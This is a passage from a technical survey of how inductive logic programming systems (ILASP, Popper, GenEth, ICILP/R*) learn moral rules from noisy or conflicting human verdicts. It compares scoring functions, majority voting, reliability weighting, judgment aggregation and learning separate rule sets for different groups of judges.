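| 8 to 12 | `wrong :- consent.` and `wrong :- averts_danger.` | The opposite of the correct rule |

Near an even split, the evidence is too weak to justify a rule with several conditions, so a very short hypothesis scores best. The opposite rule is slightly harder to learn than the correct one because it has four literals instead of three. Law and colleagues saw a similar effect on their "predecessor" problem, where the switch to the opposite rule came above 50% noise, probably because that rule was longer. With penalties of 100, length hardly matters, and ILASP would return the correct rule with up to five mistaken judges per case and its opposite with seven or more.

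The verdicts alone would not reveal the reversal, because the opposite rule would have a low score and would predict the verdicts of further judges from the same population very well. A designer could remove absurd rules from the hypothesis space, such as one that makes a disclosure wrong *because* the person consented. That would protect the learner much as δILP's limited language may have protected δILP, but it would depend on the designer's own moral judgment.

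It is easier to imagine a panel in which most judges are mistaken about one kind of case than one that gets every case backwards. If group 1 is right that breaking a confidence is wrong even when it averts serious danger, then the seven "not wrong" verdicts on case B and the one dissent on case A are mistaken. That makes 8 of the 36 labels wrong, or 22%, close to the noise level at which ILASP3 was still over 90% accurate on graphs. But ILASP returns the two-condition rule and gets case B wrong.

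If the same eight mistakes were spread out, with three on case A, three on case B and two on case C, the consent rule would win easily, with 10 points against 17. Random flipping tends to spread mistakes out like this. If each of twelve judges independently gave the wrong verdict one time in five, seven or more would be wrong on the same case only about 0.4% of the time. Whether a learner tolerates 20% noise therefore depends on where the errors fall, and results from random flips are weak evidence of how it handles errors that many judges share.

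### Description length and message length

Much of the recent work on noise in ILP uses a system called Popper, which searches for hypotheses by testing candidates and ruling out others on the basis of their failures. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, extended this approach to noisy examples with a score based on minimum description length (MDL). The idea behind MDL is that the best explanation of some data is the one that lets you write the data down most briefly, counting both the rules and the exceptions to them. In this version,

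MDL(h) = size(h) + fp(h) + fn(h),

where size is the number of literals, fp is the number of false positives (negative examples that the rules classify as positive) and fn is the number of false negatives (positive examples that they miss). If "wrong" counts as the positive label, this is the score from the running example, so ILASP with every penalty set to 1 is already minimising description length in this sense.

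In *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) proposed a more detailed score. It measures how many bits it would take to send the rules, followed by the examples and their labels. The labels need fewer bits when the rules predict them better.

The score has two reliability parameters, θ₊ and θ₋, both above 0.5. When the rules classify an example as positive, θ₊ is the probability that its label is positive too. When they classify it as negative, θ₋ is the probability that its label is negative. Writing tp and tn for the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rules get right, the labels cost

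−log₂[θ₊^tp × (1 − θ₊)^fp] − log₂[θ₋^tn × (1 − θ₋)^fn] bits.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a small task about numbers. The examples label 2 and 5 positive and 3 negative, while the rule labels every prime number positive, so it agrees with two of the three labels. With θ₊ at 0.88, the labels have a probability of 0.88² × 0.12, or about 0.093, and take 3.4 bits to encode. The complete message takes 17.5 bits because it also encodes the rule, the reliabilities and which numbers appear among the examples.

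Separate reliabilities can change which moral rule scores best. In the running example, the two-condition rule contradicts one of the twelve verdicts on the case it classifies as wrong and five of the 24 on the others. The consent rule contradicts eight of the 24 verdicts on the cases it classifies as wrong and none on case C. If θ₊ and θ₋ take the values that fit each rule best, encoding the labels takes 22.7 bits under the two-condition rule and 22.0 under the consent rule. The consent rule does better on this part of the score, despite two more errors, because all its errors are on cases it classifies as wrong and the twelve labels on case C take no bits to encode.

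This result depends on the reliability the designer assumes in advance. In their noisy tests, Sharma and colleagues started from a strong assumption that both reliabilities were very close to 1. Each verdict that a rule contradicts then adds roughly the same large penalty in bits, so the two-condition rule fits the labels better because it has fewer errors.

Sharma and colleagues compared the two scores by generating 10,000 random hypotheses for each of 30 tasks and selecting the one each score ranked highest. They added noise by giving random labels to between 10% and 50% of the training examples. This is milder than flipping the labels, because a random label can be correct. They found no significant difference between the two scores under noise, and suspect that their assumption of near-perfect reliability made the new score perform worse.

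Message length did significantly better at all eight training set sizes tested, from 1 example to 500, and the gain was largest, at 6.8 percentage points, with a single example. It also did better when the labels were lopsided. In a further experiment with a faster, approximate version, the gain was 9.2 points when every example was positive and 25.9 points when every example was negative.

One-sided labels could easily arise in ethics. A file of upheld complaints, for example, contains only conduct that somebody judged wrong. The hypothesis with the shortest description length is then `wrong.`, which classes every case as wrong, has one literal and makes no errors. The message-length score penalises such a general rule because it takes more bits to pick out the observed cases from everything the rule covers.

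### Seven cost functions compared

Hocquette and Cropper's *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) is the largest such comparison so far. They adapted Popper to find the best possible hypothesis under each of seven cost functions and ran it on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including drug design, games and image reasoning. Earlier comparisons used systems that did not always find the best hypothesis, which made it hard to separate the effect of the cost function from the effect of the search.

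Besides MDL, the seven include three basic cost functions, each with and without a rule that settles ties in favour of the shorter hypothesis. In the running example, again with "wrong" as the positive label, they would select these hypotheses once ties go to the shorter one:

| Cost function | What it minimises | Selected hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Error | All errors together | Two-condition rule |
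| FnFp | False negatives, then false positives | Consent rule |
| FpFn | False positives, then false negatives | Empty |
| MDL | All errors plus length | Two-condition rule |

FpFn returns the empty hypothesis because of the lone dissenting verdict of "not wrong" on case A. Classifying case A as wrong would create a false positive, and FpFn allows no false positives, however many false negatives result. Hocquette and Cropper also found that FpFn returned the empty hypothesis on two of their noisy domains.

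No cost function was best in every domain. Error, with or without the tie-break, averaged 87% to 88% accuracy across the domains, and MDL averaged 83%. On the twelve domains classed as noisy, Error did best overall, followed by its tie-breaking version and MDL. The four functions that prioritized one type of error did clearly worse. MDL did better than Error on five of the noisy domains, which had fairly large and balanced sets of examples, and worse on four others.

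MDL performs poorly on small samples. On a dataset about a university department, Error with the tie-break found a hypothesis of five literals that covered five positive examples and two negative ones. This was an improvement under Error because it removed five errors and introduced two. MDL also counts the five literals, so the hypothesis added seven points and saved only five, and MDL rejected it. With fewer than ten positive examples, MDL was significantly less accurate than the other functions. It was the most accurate with more than 100, but below 100 FnFp did best because it favors hypotheses that cover every positive example.

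FnFp did well with few examples and badly with noisy ones, so these findings offer mixed guidance for learning moral rules from a few disputed cases. Hocquette and Cropper recommend trying both Error and FnFp when positive examples are limited, but their results on sample size and on noise are separate, so they do not show what to do when data are both scarce and noisy. The results do suggest that a penalty of 1 per verdict, which amounts to MDL, is a poor default for a small panel. Larger penalties bring ILASP closer to Error with the tie-break.

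They also found that preferring shorter hypotheses significantly affected accuracy on synthetic data, typically improving it, but had no significant effect on real data. Researchers often build synthetic problems around a simple rule, so a preference for simplicity suits those problems. Whether it suits morality is an open question. All the hypotheses in this study were definite programs, which have no negation as failure, so the results do not directly cover rules with defaults and exceptions.

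### Combining rule sets, and other recent work

A learner can combine several hypotheses instead of relying on one. Liu and Cropper (2025), in *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles*, saved the successive hypotheses that Popper found while searching for the best one and combined their predictions by weighted vote. A hypothesis gets more weight if it classifies more of the training examples correctly and has a shorter description length. The ensemble classifies an example as positive when hypotheses with at least half the total weight do.

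If a search in the running example had saved the empty hypothesis, the consent rule and the two-condition rule in turn, their weights would be about 19%, 38% and 43%. Only the consent rule classifies case B as wrong, so the ensemble would classify the case as not wrong, by 62% to 38%.

Across 111 combinations of task and cost function, the ensembles raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average. Nearly all of this came from a cost function that puts false negatives first, where the gain was 11.8 points, compared with 0.5 for MDL and 0.2 for Error plus the tie-break. Ensembles help most when the single best hypothesis overfits, and a sensible score already prevents much of this overfitting. Ensembles also make moral verdicts harder to dispute, because a person has to examine several weighted rule sets instead of one.

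Other work from 2026 mostly applies these methods to new problems. *HyDI* (2026) uses Popper with the MDL score in a system for classifying chemicals, and *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) uses FastLAS2, a relative of ILASP, with example penalties to learn from noisy weather data. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) follow δILP in learning by numerical adjustment, and they report that their system matches or beats competing systems on several kinds of data, including synthetic data with noisy labels.

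Before learning safety rules for aviation, the system in *World2Rules* (2026) discards inconsistent batches of data. If the remaining batches conflict when combined, it drops examples until the rest are consistent. This makes sense when a conflict usually means that a program misread a record. But in case B, the learned rule would depend on which verdicts were dropped. Dropping group 1's five verdicts would lead to the two-condition rule, and dropping group 2's seven would lead to the consent rule.

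Parac and colleagues' program, which learns the stages of a task from unreliable sensors, did about as well as systems given a handwritten description of the task. Its sensors may misreport what happens during an attempt, but its labels for whether the attempt has ended and whether it succeeded are always correct. The moral equivalent would be a panel that has an unreliable account of the facts but always reaches the right verdict. Parac and colleagues also assume that each sensor's mistakes are independent of what the other sensors report, just as the error view assumes that judges make mistakes independently.

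### Where the wrong labels came from

For ethics, the main limit of this evidence is the source of the noise.

| Test | Source of the noise |
|---|---|
| Graphs, journeys and the δILP problems (Law and colleagues) | Researchers gave some examples the wrong label |
| Message length (Sharma and colleagues) | Researchers gave some examples random labels; one group of drug datasets was already noisy |
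| Ensembles (Liu and Cropper) | Researchers added 20% noise to one list-processing task; some other datasets were already noisy |
| Video (Law and colleagues) | Possible mistakes in one set of human labels |
| Noisy domains in the cost-function comparison (Hocquette and Cropper) | Mostly imperfections in real data, such as records of which chemicals cause cancer |
| Car preferences (Law and colleagues) | People whose own answers contradicted one another |

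Of these datasets, only the car preferences clearly involve human inconsistency, and ILASP3 learned from each person's preferences separately. None of the tests used moral judgments. ILASP3's high accuracy at 20% noise therefore applies to a panel of moral judges only if the judges' mistakes are distributed roughly like randomly flipped labels, and establishing that requires evidence about people.

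Even then, accuracy would be harder to measure. Law and colleagues could check a learned definition against 1,000 new graphs because whether a graph is Hamiltonian is a mathematical fact. Researchers can only check a learned rule about keeping confidences against more verdicts. If the new judges make the same mistakes as the old ones, a rule that reproduces those mistakes will look accurate.

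## Settling on one verdict per case: expert consensus, majority vote and weighted judges

The designers of most rule learners for ethics settled on one verdict per case before learning began, so these programs have never had to handle conflicting verdicts. A program that learns from labelled cases needs a definite label for each. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* explains that pathologists can label an image of tissue as healthy or abnormal, but the right answer to a moral question can be highly controversial. A program that advises hospitals must still learn from cases marked "recommend the treatment" or "advise against it".

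### Cases on which ethicists agree

MedEthEx, a mid-2000s program that advised on medical dilemmas, was an early system of this kind. Its designers, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, held that a good ethical theory should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. The program used ILP to learn when one action takes precedence over another. For a dilemma with three duties and 18 possible cases, four training cases were enough for it to learn a principle that covered the rest.

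Anderson and Anderson (2014) stated the role of agreement more explicitly in *GenEth*. Their program of the same name learns which of two actions is ethically preferable, using training cases answered by a consensus of ethicists. In one case, a driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car can either take control or leave the driver in charge. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver in charge scores −1 and +1. The ethicists prefer taking control, so GenEth records the difference between the scores, +2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy, as a positive example. It records the same numbers with their signs reversed as a negative example.

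GenEth starts with a principle so general that it covers every example, positive and negative. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle covers no negative example, and adds an alternative clause whenever this would exclude a positive one. The result must fit every case, so GenEth cannot set aside a wrong verdict.

When two verdicts conflict, Anderson and Anderson look for something missing from the case descriptions. If two cases look identical but an act is correctly judged right in one and wrong in the other, the cases must differ in some feature or in the degree of one. In the running example, an ethicist who saw cases A and B without the column on averted danger would have to add it. But no extra feature can separate the five verdicts of "wrong" on case B from the seven of "not wrong", because they concern the same case. For such conflicts, Anderson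 and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

One advantage of this policy is that a verdict shared by several experts is less likely to be a slip, which matters when the learner must fit every label. Cases that experts agree on also justify decisions better. Anderson and Anderson point out that a user can trace each clause of a learned principle back to the cases that produced it, and a person affected by a decision has less reason to object to a precedent that experts accept. They also expect consensus to be common where it is needed, since people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

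Anderson and Anderson's test of GenEth gives some idea of how common disagreement among ethicists is. They put 28 dilemmas to five ethicists, one of whom had worked on the project, and compared the answers with GenEth's. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched. The project's ethicist agreed with the program every time, and the other four agreed with it in 85% of their answers. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, so the test only partly covered new material. A majority sided with GenEth on every dilemma, which Anderson and Anderson count as a consensus. But at least one ethicist dissented on 11 of the 28, so a designer who required unanimity would have lost more than a third of the cases. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

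The drawback of relying on consensus is that contested cases drop out of the training set. In the running example, requiring unanimity would leave only case C, which all twelve judges call "not wrong", and the shortest hypothesis that fits it is the empty one. If eleven votes out of twelve are enough, cases A and C remain. The shortest hypothesis that fits both is the consent rule, which classes case B as wrong.

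So the program decides case B against the majority, even though the designer removed the case because the judges disagreed about it. Nobody averted a danger in case A or case C, so the training set contains no evidence on whether averting danger matters, and the preference for short rules determines the answer. GenEth's principles also extend to cases outside the training set, and Anderson and Anderson recommend them for provisional judgments there. A designer who doesn't want the program to decide cases the judges dispute must arrange that separately, for example by having it return no verdict.

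### Relying on one trainer

In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) used a single trainer for a customer service chatbot. The trainer types in customers' requests and the chatbot's responses, and says whether each response is ethical. An ILP system called ILED takes these examples in small batches and revises its rules after each batch.

In the first batch, the chatbot claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer labels the answer unethical. ILED begins with the rule that every answer is unethical. In the second batch, the trainer approves an answer supported by evidence, so ILED adds a condition that limits the rule to unsupported answers. Later batches lead to a rule against spreading false beliefs.

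In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022) applied a similar method to an imaginary care robot named Hal. An "ethical teacher" named Robin supplies every verdict. One resident asks Hal to fetch insulin from another resident. From six labelled situations, Hal learns that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless Hal knows that the person is not diabetic.

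Two verdicts on the same case can conflict in these systems only if the trainer is inconsistent. That makes learning easy, but the trainer's mistakes also become rules, and there is no second judge whose disagreement might expose them. As a safeguard, Dyoub and colleagues (2020) suggest that ethicists could approve the generated rules by consensus. The ethicists would then have to agree on rules instead of cases, which may not be any easier. The judges in the running example would probably split over the two-condition rule just as they split over case B.

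### ICILP/R\*: the verdict with the larger tally wins

If a designer collects verdicts from many people, the program itself can choose between them. *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) presents a system that does this, ICILP/R\*. ICILP/R\* extends ILED, which fails when its examples contradict one another.

To see why ILED fails, suppose it learns how a chatbot should respond to people in distress. Alice is sad and wants to die, and the correct response is to restrain her. ILED first builds a bottom clause, the most specific rule that fits the example:

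```
restrain(X) :- want_to_die(X), sad(X).
```

ILED then shortens Alice's bottom clause to "restrain X if X is sad". The next case is Bob, who is sad because he has lost his job, and the correct response is to encourage him. The short rule would also apply to Bob, so ILED restores the condition `want_to_die(X)` from Alice's bottom clause. But if one person recommends restraining Alice and another recommends encouraging her, the two bottom clauses have the same conditions, so ILED has no condition left to add that would separate them.

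ICILP/R\* uses this as its test for a conflict: two rules conflict if the bodies of their bottom clauses, meaning their conditions, are the same. For each bottom clause it keeps a record of the rules derived from it and a running tally,

tally = supporting examples − conflicting examples.

The system takes its examples in batches and resolves conflicts at three points:

1. Before learning from a new batch, it compares the batch with the existing rules. If an example conflicts with a rule, the system looks up both tallies and removes whichever side has the lower one.
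2. While learning, it looks for conflicts within the batch. It subtracts the number of conflicting examples from each candidate rule's tally, and deletes any rule whose result is below zero, along with the examples behind it.
3. After learning, it checks new rules against the stored examples from earlier batches. Each conflict lowers a rule's tally, and the system deletes the rule if the tally falls to zero.

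If the twelve verdicts on case B arrived in one batch, "not wrong" would have a tally of 7 − 5 = 2 and "wrong" a tally of −2, so the system would keep "not wrong". When all the conflicting verdicts share one description, as here, the method amounts to a majority vote. But ILASP can go against a narrow majority, because its score also counts the length of the hypothesis.

In GenEth, Anderson and Anderson take identical descriptions with opposite verdicts as a sign that a feature is missing and go back to the ethicist. ICILP/R\* deletes the less popular verdict, so if a missing feature did cause the conflict, the evidence for it is lost. ICILP/R\* also misses a conflict when two judges disagree about the same kind of act but one description contains an extra, irrelevant detail, because the bottom clauses then differ.

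Wang and colleagues demonstrated the system on one sentence from a teenager to a chatbot: "I am so sad, I want to die." People had suggested both restraint and encouragement, and the researchers deliberately included malicious suggestions. Restraint had the higher tally, so the system kept the rule that the chatbot should restrain a user who wants to die. The researchers then compared this rule with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They conclude that the rule is ethical and that the demonstration confirms their method.

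It does confirm that ICILP/R\* can select between contradictory suggestions and output the result as a readable rule. But the rule is ethical only because most of the suggestions were. If malicious users had outnumbered the others, the same procedure would have kept encouragement. Asimov's laws could not have prevented this, because they were not used in the learning. A designer who wants to guarantee an ethical rule has to build that guarantee into the learning task, for instance with an infinite penalty in ILASP.

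Wang and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect the system. They took 1,000 examples from the CAVIAR video dataset, replaced a small random share of the labels, trained on 90% of the examples and tested on the rest.

| Share of inconsistent labels | F1 on training examples | F1 on test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.984 | 0.933 |
| 0.2% | 0.896 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 0.836 | 0.664 |

ICILP/R\* did much better than two simpler modifications of ILED, one that discarded any batch that conflicted with the existing rules and one that stopped learning once the number of conflicts reached a limit. But about ten wrong labels in a thousand were enough to lower the test score to 0.664. Part of the drop may come from the measure, which gives rare activities as much weight as common ones, so a few errors can change the score a lot. The conflict test may also contribute, because correct labels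 can outvote a wrong one only if they belong to examples with the same description, so a wrong label on a unique example can't be outvoted.

ICILP/R\* reached an F1 of 0.85 on the full CAVIAR dataset, about the same as ILASP3's 0.842. However, Wang and colleagues took the other systems' scores from earlier papers and excluded their own results on test sets that contained impossible examples. They argue that ILASP's penalties do not suit a system that learns continuously, because nobody knows in advance which examples will be inconsistent. That objection applies to penalties that single out suspect examples, but not to the equal penalties that Law and colleagues used in most of their tasks.

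### A majority theory that no judge holds

Majority voting has another difficulty, even when every judge is careful and consistent. Suppose three judges assess acts that may involve deceit, harm or a broken promise. Judge 1 condemns an act if and only if it involves deceit, judge 2 if and only if it causes harm, and judge 3 if and only if it breaks a promise. If the designer labels each of the eight possible combinations of these features by majority vote, an act counts as wrong when it has at least two of them.

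Suppose the learner can use the features, but not their negations, as conditions, and each error has a penalty of 1. The best hypothesis then depends on how often each combination occurs in the training data.

| Hypothesis: an act is wrong if it involves... | Length | Combinations missed | Score if each occurs twice | Score if each occurs five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty: nothing is wrong) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
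| deceit | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| deceit, or harm and a broken promise | 5 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| any two of the three features | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With two examples of each combination, the best hypothesis is judge 1's rule, with a score of 6. Judge 2's and judge 3's rules score 6 as well, so the outcome depends on how the system breaks ties, and two of the three judges lose out for no reason. With five examples of each, the best hypothesis is a theory with three rules:

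```
wrong :- deceit, harm.
wrong :- deceit, broken_promise.
wrong :- harm, broken_promise.
```

This theory matches the majority on every combination, so it would predict the panel's decisions perfectly, but no judge holds it. If the program gives the readable explanation that an act was wrong because it combined deceit with harm, every judge will reject it. Judge 1 will reply that the harm was irrelevant, judge 2 that the deceit was, and judge 3 that the act was not wrong.

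Pooling the individual verdicts, as in the ILASP approach, does not avoid the problem. If fifteen judges, five for each principle, each give one verdict on each combination, the same theory wins with the lowest score, 39, and the next best hypothesis scores 40.

Philosophers and legal scholars have studied this kind of result under the name "judgment aggregation". List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each premise.

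The three moral judges are in the reverse position when an act has all three features:

| | Does deceit matter? | Does harm matter? | Does a broken promise matter? | Is the act wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

Everyone condemns the act, but a majority rejects each ground for condemning it. Taken together, the majority's answers are inconsistent, because if none of the features mattered, this act would deserve the same verdict as an act with none of them, which nobody condemns.

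List and Pettit prove that any procedure resembling majority voting in certain modest ways will also sometimes turn the consistent views of individuals into an irrational collective view. A group may therefore have to choose between following its members on every question and keeping its own answers coherent. A designer who labels cases by majority follows the judges on each case and leaves the learner to make up coherent reasons. The judges could vote on the reasons instead, but in this example that would lead to the conclusion that nothing is wrong, which overrules a unanimous verdict.

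Appeal courts are a closer parallel, because their judges may disagree about the rule itself. Lax (2007), in *Constructing Legal Rules on Appellate Courts*, shows that a court whose members prefer different rules has a collective rule that captures the majority's preferences, and that this rule can differ from each judge's own. Landa and Lax (2009), in *Legal Doctrine on Collegial Courts*, find that group decisions affect how coherent and complex legal doctrine is. The three-rule theory illustrates the added complexity, since it has nine literals and each judge's own rule has two.

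### Weighting judges by estimated reliability

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that majority voting assumes judges are equally reliable and their verdicts are statistically independent. Giving careless judges less weight seems sensible, but measuring a judge's reliability appears to require the correct verdicts, which the designer is still trying to find.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate error rates without them. Their application was medical records, in which observers may make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true answer. The method alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the observers' reliability:

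1. Start with a guess about the true label of each case, such as the majority verdict.
2. Use these labels to estimate how common each label is, and how often each judge gives each verdict when a given label is true.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For M judges, the calculation in step 3 is

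P(true label is k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(v₁ | k) × … × θ_M(v_M | k),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", π(k) is the share of cases whose true label is k, and θ_m(v_m | k) is the probability that judge m gives the verdict v_m when the true label is k. Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's.

The method works well when those assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared it with majority voting in simulations with known answers. With five expert annotators and seven mediocre ones, the method recovered 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more of the correct labels. The gain grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators' error rates depended on the true label, because the method estimates a separate error rate for each label, which majority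 voting does not do.

That strength can become a weakness for moral verdicts. A judge with stricter principles than the majority will often say "wrong" about acts the majority permits, but rarely the reverse. The algorithm cannot distinguish such a judge from one whose errors depend on the true label.

In the running example, suppose the procedure starts from the majority verdicts, so that only case A is wrong. All seven judges in group 2 then have perfect records. Four of the five in group 1 are right about A but call one of the two permissible acts wrong, which gives them an error rate of 50% on such acts. When the procedure returns to case B, the probability that the disclosure is wrong comes out as zero, because seven judges who have never missed a wrong act say that this one is not wrong. A vote of seven to five has become a certainty. (In practice, programs usually smooth the estimates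 to avoid probabilities of exactly zero.)

If the procedure starts from the verdicts of those four judges in group 1 instead, its result is equally certain, but now the disclosure in case B *is* wrong and group 2 looks unreliable. The verdicts don't show which group has the better principle. The first solution makes the observed verdicts 64 times as probable as the second does, but only because it implies five imperfect records instead of eight.

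More data of the same kind would not help group 1. Suppose the judges consider ten cases, two like A, six like B and two like C. The four judges in group 1 who always agree would match the majority on only four cases, which is worse than tossing a coin, even though they apply one principle consistently. With fewer cases like B in the sample, the same judges would look quite reliable.

Some refinements reduce this problem. A model called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes alongside the Dawid–Skene method, also estimates how difficult each case is. The probability that judge m labels case i correctly is

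1 / (1 + exp(−α_m β_i)),

where α_m is the judge's ability and β_i is higher for easier cases. When β_i is near zero, even an able judge is right only about half the time, so a dissenting verdict says little about the judge. GLAD could therefore treat case B as hard instead of treating group 1 as incompetent. But it still assumes that case B has one correct label and that some of the judges have missed it.

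The designer can also anchor the estimates in labels they trust. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this with 400 human annotations when it combined the labels of two language models. In ethics, trusted labels would have to come from somebody's moral judgment, so the designer would still have to choose whose verdicts to trust. Cases that nearly everyone agrees on could expose careless judges, but the four consistent members of group 1 would pass such a test as easily as group 2, so it would not settle case B.

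A judge's inconsistency over time is more useful evidence of carelessness. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) calculates reliability from annotators' agreement with each other and with themselves when they label the same item twice. Weighting judges only by self-agreement would give less weight to those who answer at random and full weight to a consistent minority. The repeated questions in the study by Keswani and colleagues suggest that it would also give less weight to some judges who had changed their minds after reflection.

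For subjective tasks such as identifying offensive language, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests giving higher quality scores to more sensitive annotators or to those from minority demographics, whose views a majority vote could hide. If each judge in group 1 counted one and a half times, the five "wrong" verdicts on case B would outweigh the seven "not wrong" ones by 7.5 to 7. Choosing such weights means deciding whose judgment should count for more, so the designer has to defend them on moral grounds, not as estimates of accuracy.

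Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their system, which tends to learn rules that most people accept. Because ethical standards differ between regions, they recommend building a separate set of rules for each one.

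## Learning separate rule sets for different judges or groups

A program can also learn separate rule sets for members of the same panel. The argument for this is that each judge may be perfectly consistent, and that much of the apparent noise comes from pooling their verdicts. In the running example, the best pooled rule contradicts 6 of the 36 verdicts. Only one of those, the "not wrong" on case A, contradicts the principle of the judge's own group. The other five looked like errors because the learner had to fit one rule to two principles.

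In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) found a similar effect in a larger dataset. Twenty-three annotators labelled 35,108 tweets with the moral values each tweet expressed, such as care or loyalty. A language model without information about who gave each label predicted individual labels with an average F1 of 0.626. Adding a layer with separate parameters for each annotator raised this to 0.728. Random mistakes would not have been predictable in this way, so much of the disagreement was systematic.

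The differences between annotators were not necessarily all moral, though. A simpler version of the layer, which adjusted only how readily each annotator used each label, reached 0.668. It did about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced the learned adjustments with figures based on how often each annotator had used each label. Some annotators may just be more cautious about saying that a tweet expresses a moral value at all.

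### One task per judge, one per group, or one for everyone

The simplest design runs ILASP once for each judge. Each judge in the running example gave only three verdicts, so the penalties need to be high, say 100. Four members of group 1 then get the consent rule, and all seven members of group 2 get the two-condition rule. The remaining judge said "not wrong" on case A, "wrong" on B and "not wrong" on C, and the shortest rule that fits is:

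```
wrong :- averts_danger.
```

If the verdict on case A was a slip, ILASP has learned from it a rule that preventing danger makes a disclosure wrong. The other judges' verdicts could have revealed the slip, but this judge's learning task does not include them.

Running ILASP once for each group avoids this problem. Even with penalties of 1, group 1's task returns the consent rule and group 2's returns the two-condition rule, each with a score of 3. Group 1's other members outvote the dissenter on case A by four to one. However, ILASP must then learn each shared principle twice, each time from only part of the evidence.

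A shared task keeps all the verdicts together and records the judge's group as a fact in each example's context. In their tutorial, Law and colleagues use contexts this way for the weather, so that a traveller can prefer one journey when it is raining and another when it is not. Here the fact `group1` marks the verdicts of group 1, and its absence marks those of group 2:

```
#pos(a1_wrong@4,     {wrong}, {},      {group1.}).
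#pos(a1_not_wrong@1, {},      {wrong}, {group1.}).
#pos(a2_wrong@7,     {wrong}, {},      {}).
#pos(b1_wrong@5,     {wrong}, {},      {averts_danger. group1.}).
#pos(b2_not_wrong@7, {},      {wrong}, {averts_danger.}).
#pos(c1_not_wrong@5, {},      {wrong}, {consent. group1.}).
#pos(c2_not_wrong@7, {},      {wrong}, {consent.}).
```

Rules can now mention the group, which increases the number of possible rules from 9 to 27 and the number of hypotheses from 512 to about 134 million. The lowest score is 7, and this hypothesis achieves it:

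```
wrong :- not consent, not averts_danger.
wrong :- not consent, group1.
```

It has six literals and leaves only the dissenting verdict on case A uncovered. The best pooled rule scored 9.

| Case | Rule for everyone | Extra rule for group 1 | Result for group 1 | Result for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | applies | applies | wrong | wrong |
| B | does not apply | applies | wrong | not wrong |
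| C | does not apply | does not apply | not wrong | not wrong |

Group 1's extra rule makes the general one redundant, so the consent rule alone determines its judgments. Group 2 has only the two-condition rule. Both groups condemn a disclosure made without consent that averts no danger, and neither condemns a disclosure made with consent. The atom `wrong` now means "wrong by this group's standards", so the program cannot classify a new case until someone specifies a group.

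One other hypothesis also scores 7. It replaces the extra rule with `wrong :- averts_danger, group1.`, which would mean that group 1 objects to a disclosure *because* it averts danger. The two hypotheses differ only when the person consented and the disclosure averted a danger, which happens in none of the three cases. A single "not wrong" verdict from group 1 on such a case would rule out the odd rule.

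ILASP learns the extra rule because the rule adds three literals but removes five penalties. If group 1 had only two members, ILASP would omit the rule and treat both members' judgments of case B as errors. ILASP will therefore learn a small minority's principle only if the minority's judgments carry higher penalties or cover more cases.

In this small example, the two separate tasks have a combined score of 6 and the shared task scores 7, because the shared hypothesis has to specify the group. But suppose all twelve judges also condemned selling a secret, even with consent. The rule `wrong :- sold.` would add two literals to the shared hypothesis and four to the separate ones. The shared task would then have the better score, 9 against 10, and would learn the rule from all twelve judges.

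### Learning one person's preferences

Law and colleagues used the per-person design to learn rankings in the car and sushi experiments described earlier. ILASP represents rankings with weak constraints. For example, `:~ bus.[1@2]` adds a penalty of 1, at priority level 2, to any answer set that contains `bus`. Answer sets with a lower total penalty at the highest priority level rank higher, and lower levels only break ties.

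Law and colleagues explain that weak constraints cannot be learned from positive and negative examples, because those examples specify what should or should not be an answer set, and weak constraints do not affect which sets are answer sets. *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (2015) therefore introduced a framework that learns from ordered answer sets. An ordering example consists of two partial descriptions and a record of which one the person prefers, or that the person likes them equally. It can carry a penalty like any other example.

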